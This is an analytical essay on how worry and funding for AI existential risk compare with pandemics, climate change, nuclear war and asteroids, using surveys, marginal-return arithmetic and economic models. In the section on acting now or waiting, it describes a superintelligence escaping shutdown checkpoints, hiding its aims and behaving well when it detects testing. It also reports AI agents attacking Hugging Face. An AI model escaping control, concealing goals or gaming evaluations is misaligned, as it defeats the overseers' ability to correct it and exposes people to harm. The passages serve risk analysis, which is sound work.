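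Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested directly how such narratives affect readers. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total, mostly Americans. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the texts would differ in subject but not in style.

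As expected, the extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harm rose by 0.18 points. Participants in every group also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

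One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The third experiment, with 4,800 participants, found a rise of 0.11 points. The published *p*-value for that rise implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a true drop of 0.42 is unlikely, though a small one is possible.

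This is good evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make people stop caring about bias or misinformation. But participants rated each harm separately, so they could rate everything highly without choosing between harms. The experiments also couldn't measure the effect of years of such headlines. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the result doesn't settle what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

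Surveys about priorities often don't ask what people would give up. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, questioned people before and after a Harvard talk based on a book that predicts human extinction from superintelligence. Soares, a co-author of the book, gave the talk. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the share who agreed that AI extinction should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war rose from 93% to 96%, and the share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%. People who choose to attend such a talk are not typical, and the survey didn't ask them whether they now cared less about pandemics or which priority they would cut to make room for AI.

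### What COVID-19 did to concern about climate change

According to the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis in psychology, people who become more worried about one threat become less worried about others. Research before the COVID-19 pandemic had found that concern about climate change fell during the recession that began in 2008. The pandemic was a much harsher test of the hypothesis, because it was an enormous new threat that arrived while climate protests were still prominent in the news.

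Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, surveyed the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and June 2020, after three months of lockdown. Respondents rated climate change as serious as before on three of four measures. On the fourth, its seriousness for themselves and their families, the average rating fell by only 0.10 points on a five-point scale. Asked which was the bigger threat to the future of the world, 55% chose climate change and 33% COVID-19.

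Attention to climate change fell much more than worry about it. The share of UK tweets that mentioned "climate" dropped from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% in the following months. *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* (Spisak, State and colleagues, 2022) found a similar drop on Facebook. Links about climate change made up 0.25% of all links that Americans shared on a typical day before late March 2020, but only 0.05% from then until August. The number of climate links fell as well as their share, so an increase in pandemic news can't explain the whole drop. Sharing recovered for a while in the autumn, during record wildfires in the western United States.

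*Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) compared attention and worry in the United States, Italy and China. As people paid more attention to COVID-19 and worried more about it, they paid less attention to climate change but didn't worry less about it. The researchers found that this couldn't be fully explained by people seeing the two crises as related and fear of one spilling over into the other. An earlier version of the work, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (2020), found the same pattern for terrorism, which has little to do with COVID-19.

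Some evidence, however, suggests that worry about one danger can reduce worry about another. Smirnov and Hsieh (2022), in *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry*, found that tweets about climate change expressed less fear and anger when COVID-19 cases and deaths rose. They used nearly 19 million tweets, according to Stony Brook Medicine's *Study Shows Pandemic Led to Less Public Concern About Climate Change* (2022). But the most worried people may have been tweeting about something else, which would make the remaining climate tweets calmer even if nobody's worry had changed. A follow-up, *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025), found that the effect was strongest in 2020 and weakened over the next two years.

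Overall, these studies support Richards and colleagues' claim about finite attention better than Pinker's claim about finite anxiety. They also suggest that AI is unlikely to reduce worry about other dangers by much, since even a pandemic that killed millions of people had little effect on worry about the climate. AI could still take news coverage away from other dangers.

However, surveys of public worry don't measure how much money or legislative time a danger receives. *Credible Threat* found that people who saw pandemics or climate change as more threatening were more likely to support government spending on research into them, so worry probably has some influence on funding. But officials can run out of time for a problem even if voters remain worried about it. The pandemic delayed the UN climate conference planned for Glasgow in November 2020 by a year, although the British public was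 about as concerned about the climate as before. Finding out whether AI has had a similar effect would require comparing what committees, regulators and ministers worked on before and after AI became prominent.

### What AI researchers worry about most

If the risk of extinction does take up limited attention, it matters whether AI experts think it deserves that attention. In an open-ended question, University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers in more than 90 countries what worried them most about AI. Ananya Karanam, who sorted most of the answers by hand, reports that only 3.4% named existential risk. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Another 4.0% named the problem of aligning or controlling AI, which is closely related to existential risk.

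This can be consistent with the 2023 survey in which half of the AI researchers put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 5% or more. A researcher who thinks there is a 5% chance of extinction may still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. The categories are also broad. Few of the people who mentioned misuse said what kind they meant, so some may have been thinking of fake videos and others of engineered viruses.

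Saeri and colleagues asked their 272 experts to choose the three AI risks that concerned them most over the following five years. The most common choices were:

| Risk | Share of experts who chose it |
|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% |
| Concentration of power | 23.5% |
| Disinformation and influence | 22.1% |
| Loss of a shared sense of reality | 21.6% |
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.6% |

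No risk concerned as many as a third of the experts. They also worried about some risks that they didn't consider especially severe. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth out of 24 for concern but twentieth for severity. The five-year limit makes extinction by superintelligence less likely to rank highly, because many people expect it later, if at all.

Both surveys support the critics' claim that most AI researchers have more immediate worries than a machine takeover. They give less support to a sharp division between present harms and future catastrophes, since AI-assisted weapons and extreme concentrations of power could be both. Because both surveys covered only AI, they can't show whether researchers would rank it above or below pandemics, nuclear war or climate change.

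### Who pays for what

Spending on different dangers is hard to compare because the available totals cover very different things. The Climate Policy Initiative, a research group, counts public and private investment in anything that cuts emissions or helps people adapt to a warmer climate. That includes wind farms and electric cars, which investors and drivers buy partly for their own benefit. ClimateWorks, a foundation, counts only donations for cutting emissions. For pandemics, the best-known figure is a 2022 estimate by the World Health Organization and the World Bank of what preparedness would cost each year, not what is spent on it.

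| Danger | Approximate yearly amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| AI | $100 million (2024) | Donations for AI safety work outside the big AI companies |
| Nuclear war | $50 million (around 2020) | Donations for reducing nuclear risk |
| Nuclear war | $2.5 billion (mid-2020s) | The US programme that secures nuclear material and limits the spread of weapons |
| Pandemics | $31 billion (2022 target) | What preparedness would cost, mainly in low- and middle-income countries |
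| Climate change | $9 billion to $16 billion (2023) | Donations for cutting emissions |
| Climate change | $1.9 trillion (2023) | All public and private investment, including clean energy and transport |

The AI figure is the least certain and probably the most out of date. It leaves out safety research inside AI companies, which is hard to separate from work that makes their products better. It also leaves out government spending. Britain alone gave an initial £100 million to the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute. Comparing $100 million with $1.9 trillion would make AI safety look far more neglected than it is. The two figures for donations are a fairer comparison, and they still suggest that donors gave roughly a hundred times as much to cut emissions as to make AI safe.

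None of these totals shows that money moved from one field to another. The clearest large funding losses happened for other reasons. The MacArthur Foundation, then the biggest private funder of work on nuclear risk, announced in 2021 that it was leaving the field, after an evaluation found that its programme was unlikely to achieve its main goal. In March 2022 the Biden administration asked Congress for more than $80 billion over five years to prepare for pandemics, and Congress didn't provide it. Both decisions came before the public alarm about AI that followed ChatGPT. In 2025 the United States dismantled its main foreign aid agency as part of a broader campaign against foreign aid. The agency had paid for disease surveillance and malaria control in poor countries.

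There is better evidence of diversion among people who already work on existential risk. In 2025 the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which had long recommended work on pandemics and nuclear war as well as AI, announced that it would concentrate on helping the arrival of artificial general intelligence go well. That probably leads some talented people to work on AI instead of other dangers. Within AI policy, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in the same year and said that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Critics of the extinction debate had feared this kind of narrowing, although the renamed institute emphasised crime and national security as much as loss of control.

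Concern about AI can also bring new resources to other causes. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, have made commitments to Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab. AI companies would probably not have committed that much to pandemic defence if nobody had worried about what their models might do.

How much other causes lose therefore depends on where the next dollar for AI safety comes from. An AI company that hires more safety researchers takes nothing from malaria control, but a foundation that funds both AI safety and biosecurity from one budget has to give less to one if it gives more to the other. If donors moved $100 million a year from climate to AI safety, donations for cutting emissions would fall by about 1%. Donations for reducing nuclear risk couldn't cover that amount, since they totalled only about $50 million a year even before MacArthur left.

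## How to rank many risks for the next unit of money or effort

Moving money from one danger to another helps only if it prevents more harm there. The relevant measure is the marginal return, which is the harm that the next unit of money or effort would avert. This can be very different from the average so far. For example, a country's first disease laboratory may detect most outbreaks, while its tenth adds very little.

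To estimate a marginal return, people need to know how probable a disaster is, how much harm it would do, and how much the next unit of effort would reduce that expected loss. They also need to know when the work must be done, since a vaccine that arrives after an epidemic is too late to prevent its deaths. The objection from unintelligent threats is mainly about probability and harm, so it isn't enough to rank the risks.

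### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

The best-known method of comparison comes from effective altruism, a movement of people who try to do as much good as they can with limited resources. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* splits the marginal return into parts that are easier to estimate:

- Importance, or scale, is the good that solving a given share of the problem would do.
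- Tractability, or solvability, is the share of the problem that a given percentage increase in resources would solve.
- Neglectedness is the percentage increase in resources that an extra dollar would bring about.

As *Formalizing the cause prioritization framework* sets out, the middle units cancel when these are multiplied together:

(good done / % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra dollar) = good done / extra dollar

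Suppose pandemics kill an expected 4 million people per decade and $10 billion already goes towards preventing them. Solving 1% of the problem would save 40,000 lives. If a 1% increase in resources solves 0.1% of the problem, it saves 4,000 lives. A 1% increase costs $100 million, so an extra $1 billion would save about 40,000 lives. If the field already had $100 billion, the same $1 billion would be only a 1% increase and save 4,000 lives.

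Tractability can vary as much as neglectedness does. 80,000 Hours suggests that doubling the resources for a problem might reduce its damage by 10% to 100% where progress is easy, but by only 1% where progress is slow. A field with a hundredth of another field's money therefore has no advantage over it if doubling the smaller budget would solve only a hundredth as much of the problem.

People often argue that AI safety deserves money because it receives so little. They usually reason that funders back the best projects first, so returns diminish as a field grows. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* argues that diminishing returns may be less common than people assume, and that even where they occur, they don't guarantee a higher marginal return in the more neglected field. A field may be small because nobody knows what to do with more money. Some projects, such as a vaccine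 factory, also achieve almost nothing until they reach a certain size.

Anyone who can estimate directly what an extra $1 billion would achieve doesn't need a separate figure for neglectedness. They can compare risks using only each risk's probability, its harm and the percentage by which the money would cut that risk.

### A pandemic and an AI catastrophe compared

A pandemic that would kill 20 million people and has a 20% chance of happening in the next decade has an expected loss of 4 million lives. If $1 billion cuts that chance by one hundredth, from 20% to 19.8%, it saves 40,000 lives on average.

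Now take an AI catastrophe that would kill all 8 billion people, and suppose that $1 billion cuts its chance by 0.5% of itself. The money does as much good as the pandemic spending if:

8 billion × *p* × 0.005 = 40,000

The break-even probability is *p* = 0.1% per decade. Above it, the next billion should go to AI, and below it, to pandemics. If the money cuts the AI risk by a relative 0.05% only, the break-even probability rises to 1%. All of these numbers are invented to illustrate how the inputs combine. The table gives the expected lives saved by $1 billion of AI spending, for comparison with the 40,000 saved by the pandemic spending.

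| Chance of AI catastrophe per decade | $1 billion cuts it by 0.5% | By 0.05% | By 0.005% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 4,000 | 400 | 40 |
| 0.1% | 40,000 | 4,000 | 400 |
| 1% | 400,000 | 40,000 | 4,000 |
| 10% | 4 million | 400,000 | 40,000 |

Forecasts of extinction by AI lie on both sides of these break-even points. If the risk is spread evenly over the years each forecast covers, the superforecasters' 0.38% is about 0.05% per decade, the AI experts' 3% is about 0.4%, and Toby Ord's 10% is about 1%. With a cut of 0.5%, AI would rank above pandemics on the experts' and Ord's figures, but below them on the superforecasters'. With a cut of 0.05%, the two would be about equal on Ord's figure, and pandemics would rank first on the other two. The risk may not be spread evenly, though, since many people who worry about AI expect most of the danger within the next few decades.

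People argue far more about the probability of an AI catastrophe than about the percentage by which extra money or effort would reduce it, but a tenfold error in either has the same effect on the ranking. The reduction is also hard to measure. Researchers can count how many infections a vaccine prevents, but nobody has seen a superintelligence behave better because of a safety technique. A critic could therefore accept a fairly high probability of AI catastrophe and still spend the next billion on vaccines.

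The harm figure is also debatable. If the AI catastrophe killed 800 million people rather than everyone, the break-even probability would be ten times as high. If the harm of extinction also included 8 billion people who would otherwise have been born, the break-even probability would be half the original figure. A count of deaths also leaves out the harm of a future in which people survive but permanently lose control to AI.

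Pandemic spending might also prevent extinction. Suppose there is a 0.01% chance per decade of an engineered pandemic that kills everyone, and the same $1 billion also reduces that chance by a relative 1%. This saves another 8,000 expected lives, so the break-even probability for AI rises from 0.1% to 0.12%, assuming the larger cut. If the engineered pandemic were as likely as the AI catastrophe, pandemic spending would easily be the better choice.

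A threat's intelligence matters to this calculation only through its effect on the other inputs. A threat that can plan might reach survivors whom a virus would miss, which would increase the harm. It might also respond to a defence by trying harder, making the next unit of money less effective, or by giving up, making it more effective. Once the estimates include these effects, giving AI extra weight for being intelligent would count them twice. It would be equally mistaken to give AI less weight because viruses can kill without intelligence.

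### Why large risks can't be judged one at a time

The break-even example treats each risk separately. This works for $1 billion, which is less than 0.001% of annual world output, but it can go wrong when a government considers several programmes that would each take a noticeable share of national income. The economists Martin and Pindyck (2015) showed in *Averting Catastrophes* that a society may do best not to avert some catastrophes, even if averting each one would be worth its cost when considered alone.

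They measure the benefit of averting a catastrophe by *w*, the largest share of consumption that society would give up forever to get rid of it. The cost is τ, the share it would actually have to give up. They then convert both into changes in welfare, using a number η for how much more a given loss hurts people who already have less:

*B* = (1 − *w*)^(1−η) − 1

*K* = (1 − τ)^(1−η) − 1

For η above 1, society should choose the set of catastrophes with the highest value of:

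(1 + the sum of the *B*s) / (the product of the (1 + *K*)s)

Doing nothing has a value of 1. Martin and Pindyck summarise the rule as "benefits add, costs multiply". Costs multiply because giving up another fifth of its income is more painful for a society that has already given up a third.

In one of their examples, η is 2 and there are three catastrophes, X, Y and Z. Society would pay up to half of its consumption to avert X, and averting it would cost a third, so *B* is 1 and *K* is 0.5. Society would pay up to three-eighths to avert either Y or Z, and averting either one would cost a fifth, so *B* is 0.6 and *K* is 0.25 for each.

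| Catastrophes averted | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.00 |
| Y | 1.6 / 1.25 | 1.28 |
| X | 2 / 1.5 | 1.33 |
| X, Y and Z | 3.2 / (1.5 × 1.25 × 1.25) | 1.37 |
| X and Y | 2.6 / (1.5 × 1.25) | 1.39 |
| Y and Z | 2.2 / (1.25 × 1.25) | 1.41 |

X is the best choice if society can avert only one catastrophe, but the best overall plan leaves X out. A government that chose programmes one at a time, starting with the most valuable, would miss this plan. After averting X, it should add another programme only if that programme's *B*/*K* is more than 1 plus the benefits already secured. Y passes because its ratio is 2.4 and the threshold is 2. Adding Y raises the threshold to 2.6, so Z, whose ratio is also 2.4, fails, and the government ends up with X and Y.

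A long list of smaller dangers can cause the same problem. Suppose there are 100 separate catastrophes, and averting each is worth 2% of consumption but costs 1.5%. Every programme passes an ordinary cost-benefit test, but with η at 2, society should avert only about 17 of the catastrophes, because paying for more would leave people too poor. This result gives some support to Pinker's complaint about ever-growing lists of doomsday scenarios, though it applies to familiar dangers as much as to exotic ones.

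Martin and Pindyck also applied their rule to rough figures for seven dangers: a very deadly virus, climate change, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods, storms and earthquakes. They assumed that the virus had a 2% chance of arriving each year and that averting it would cost 2% of consumption. The virus was worth averting in both of their main calculations. With η at 2, society should avert everything except climate catastrophe and earthquakes. With η at 4, it should avert climate catastrophe but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes. A higher η gives more weight to severe losses, so it raises the priority of averting climate catastrophe, which is rare but severe in their model. It would probably do the same for an AI catastrophe.

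AI is not on their list, and human extinction would be hard to add. In their model, welfare falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, so treating extinction as a total loss of consumption would bring back the infinite stakes of Pascal's wager. They also acknowledge that their figures for terrorism are largely guesses. Their more useful point for AI is that one programme may reduce several dangers. In the example above, one programme that averted both Y and Z for the cost of averting one would be worth 2.2/1.25, or 1.76, compared with 1.41 for the best plan in the table. Early detection of outbreaks could have this advantage, and so could safeguards against the misuse of AI for biological attacks and cyberattacks.

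### What COVID-19 suggests about spending on AI

The Stanford economist Jones (2025) argues in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* for spending enough to reduce AI risk that Martin and Pindyck's warning would matter. He starts from the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP, mostly because people limited their economic activity, to deal with a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade or two is at least that large.

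US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual US GDP per person of about $85,000. This calculation counts only people who are already alive, not future generations.

The comparison with COVID-19 has limits. Jones accepts that the pandemic was short and that nobody has shown 4% to be the right amount. People also knew they could avoid infection by staying at home, whereas no equally simple step is known to reduce the risk from AI.

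His model therefore includes how well the money works. A typical person divides income between consumption and reducing a single extinction risk, which arrives at the end of a ten-year period. In the main case, the risk is 1% if nobody spends anything. Money can remove at most half of it, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. If *g* is total spending measured in years of GDP, the remaining risk is:

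0.5% + 0.5% × 0.5^*g*

Jones concludes that the country should spend 15.8% of GDP each year for ten years, which would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If the initial risk were 0.5%, it should spend 8.3%. He then ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, including initial risks from zero to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%, generally because the risk was small or money did little to reduce it.

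In January 2026, Jones told Gilson (2026) for a Stanford business school article that the right amount to spend is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". One per cent of US GDP would be more than $310 billion a year.

These results don't seem to follow from the assumptions in the March 2025 version of the paper. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person, but cutting the risk by a third of a percentage point is worth only about $33,000 per person at $10 million a life. The mismatch seems to arise because the model counts the ten years of lost consumption as a single year but measures the value of the rest of a person's life in years. If the lost consumption counts for all ten years, the best amount to spend in the main case is zero, and spending becomes worthwhile only when the initial risk is above about 2.4%. At a risk of 5%, the best amount would be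 about 8% of GDP a year.

This correction doesn't defeat the case for spending on AI safety. Jones counts only the benefit to the people who pay, but preventing extinction would also save everyone else. If Americans paid for the whole programme and valued foreign lives as highly as their own, spending would become worthwhile at an initial risk of about 0.1%. That threshold is above the superforecasters' figure for a decade and below the AI experts' figure. The first few billion dollars might also achieve much more than his formula implies, since he based it on the effect of spending an entire year's GDP.

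Even if AI spending passes this kind of test, the money may do more good elsewhere. Under Jones's main assumptions, an extra $1 billion would cut AI risk by about 0.001% of its current level and save around 900 lives worldwide on average. The pandemic spending in the earlier example saves 40,000. Jones's method can also justify very large sums for other dangers. He and two colleagues earlier estimated that society would give up 28% of GDP to avoid COVID-19 deaths, assuming a mortality rate of 0.44%. A government can't just add such figures together, because each programme leaves less income to pay for the rest.

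### Acting now or waiting for a warning

A risk can be serious without needing money this year. Richards and colleagues expect AI to pass visible checkpoints before it becomes that serious a risk. They also argue that planning for far-off AI is impractical because uncertainty grows so quickly the further ahead we look. If they are right, governments can spend on present dangers now and turn to superintelligence once AI starts passing those checkpoints.

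Swoboda and colleagues reply to this in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* by separating checkpoints before superintelligence from those after it. The later ones include giving the system access to weapons, letting it run a fully automated economy and deciding whether to shut it down. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that people could rely on any of these. A superintelligence might earn money on financial markets, persuade people to help it, break into military networks and copy itself to many places before anyone tried to switch it off.

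This reply assumes that the superintelligence is already extremely capable and has access to the outside world. The reply is weaker against Richards and colleagues' point that robots and factories improve more slowly than software, because even a very persuasive system could not get a chip factory built overnight. But a system that could hide its aims would have a reason to wait until the factories existed, and people might then pass the checkpoints without noticing anything wrong.

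Swoboda and colleagues consider the decision to build a superintelligence a more promising checkpoint. Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer is "don't build one". To follow it, people would have to recognise that they were about to build something dangerous and then all agree to stop, and Swoboda and colleagues doubt they would do either. New abilities have appeared in AI models without their developers predicting them, and tools for examining a model's inner workings can give plausible but misleading explanations. Competition also gives companies a reason to play down the danger. When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, none of the leading developers joined it.

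That example became less convincing in August 2026, when Axios reported that OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face. So a company can stop when it sees a clear warning. But OpenAI stopped on its own and only after the attack, which is much easier than getting every developer to stop before anything has gone wrong.

Waiting has advantages, because later researchers will have more advanced systems to study and may waste less effort. Suppose $1 billion would be five times as effective after a clear warning as it is today. Waiting is then better if the warning has more than a one-in-five chance of coming early enough for the money to be useful. On average, waiting achieves 1.5 times as much as spending now if that chance is 30%, and half as much if it is 10%.

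When to start work on a risk depends on how long the work takes. A government can order a company to switch off a model within hours, but training researchers or negotiating a treaty takes years. It therefore makes sense to start the slow work early and leave some of the rest until the technology is clearer. Pandemics also require early work, since a country can't build a vaccine factory in the week after an outbreak. However, an outbreak could happen in any year, so pandemic preparations also protect people in the meantime. Early work on superintelligence would protect people less in the meantime if superintelligence is decades away.

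### How asteroid surveys settled a priority

Astronomers can be confident that a large asteroid strike is improbable because they have searched for the asteroids that could cause one. In 1998 NASA set out to find at least 90% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across, and it reached that goal around 2010. None of those it found is on course to hit the Earth in the next century.

In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance that an asteroid between one and ten kilometres across hits the Earth in an average century at about 1 in 6,000. Astronomers had found about 95% of these asteroids and ruled out impacts from them over the next hundred years, so the remaining 5% posed a risk of only about 1 in 120,000 in that period. The surveys showed that a large deflection programme was not urgent, and they cost a tiny fraction of what such a programme would.

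Measuring a risk can also raise its priority for a while. In February 2025 astronomers briefly estimated a chance of about 3% that a smaller asteroid, 2024 YR4, would hit the Earth in 2032. Further observations reduced this almost to zero within days. If they had instead shown that an impact was likely, governments would have had almost eight years to prepare and a good estimate of where the asteroid would strike.

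Information is most valuable when two options look about equally good. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is either 0.01% or 1% per decade, with both equally plausible, and $1 billion would reduce that chance by a thousandth. The money would save either 800 lives or 80,000, an average of 40,400, which is almost the same as the 40,000 from pandemic spending. If researchers could find out which probability was right, the billion would go to pandemics if the risk was low and to AI if it was high, saving 60,000 lives on average. Finding out would therefore save almost 20,000 more lives on average for every billion still to be spent.

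AI researchers have nothing as reliable as a telescope survey for asteroids. They can test whether a model helps people make a virus or breaks rules to complete a task, and such tests may well be among the best uses of the next unit of money. But astronomers can predict an asteroid's orbit from known physics, while a test of today's AI reveals only a little about systems that don't exist yet. A misaligned AI might also behave well during a test if it worked out that people were testing it, so a good result would be less reassuring than a survey that found no asteroids heading for Earth.

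### How governments rank risks

Governments rarely rank dangers by marginal return. The 2023 edition of Britain's National Risk Register rates 89 risks from one to five for likelihood and impact. For accidents and natural hazards, officials estimate the chance that a reasonable worst case will happen within five years. They put a pandemic in the 5–25% band and gave it the highest impact rating, based on a scenario with up to 840,000 deaths in Britain.

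These scales work well for planning hospital beds and emergency supplies, but they can't rank extinction against other disasters. The top band for deaths begins at just over 1,000, so an event that killed 2,000 people would get the same score for deaths as one that killed everyone in the country. The lowest band for likelihood covers everything below 0.2%. A 0.1% chance of AI extinction per decade, the first break-even point in the earlier example, is about 0.05% over five years, so it would fall in the same band as a risk a thousand times smaller.

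The 2023 register describes AI as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term challenge that gradually weakens the economy or national security, and doesn't give it a place of its own on this grid. It mentions harms such as misinformation. In 2025 the government published a separate analysis of 26 chronic risks, grouped by theme. Treating chronic risks separately makes sense for the gradual effects of AI, which have no single date to prepare for, but much less sense for a sudden loss of control. It also makes AI hard to compare with a pandemic, because the two are in different documents.

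The United States has tried a more direct comparison. A 2022 law required the government to assess global catastrophic risks, and RAND published the resulting *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* in 2024. It covers AI, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, severe pandemics, nuclear war and rapid climate change. RAND concluded that the overall risk was likely to increase over the following decade, mostly because of human activity. It treated AI partly as something that could make nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers worse, so adding up the separate risks could count the same deaths twice.

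RAND's assessment covers AI alongside natural and human-made dangers without assuming that intelligence makes a threat more or less important. However, its estimates for asteroids rest on far better evidence than its judgements about AI, and the size of a risk doesn't determine where the next dollar should go. A supervolcanic eruption could be terrible, for example, but nobody knows how to stop one. Money for that risk might do more good if spent on ways to grow food without much sunlight, which would also help after a nuclear war or an asteroid strike.
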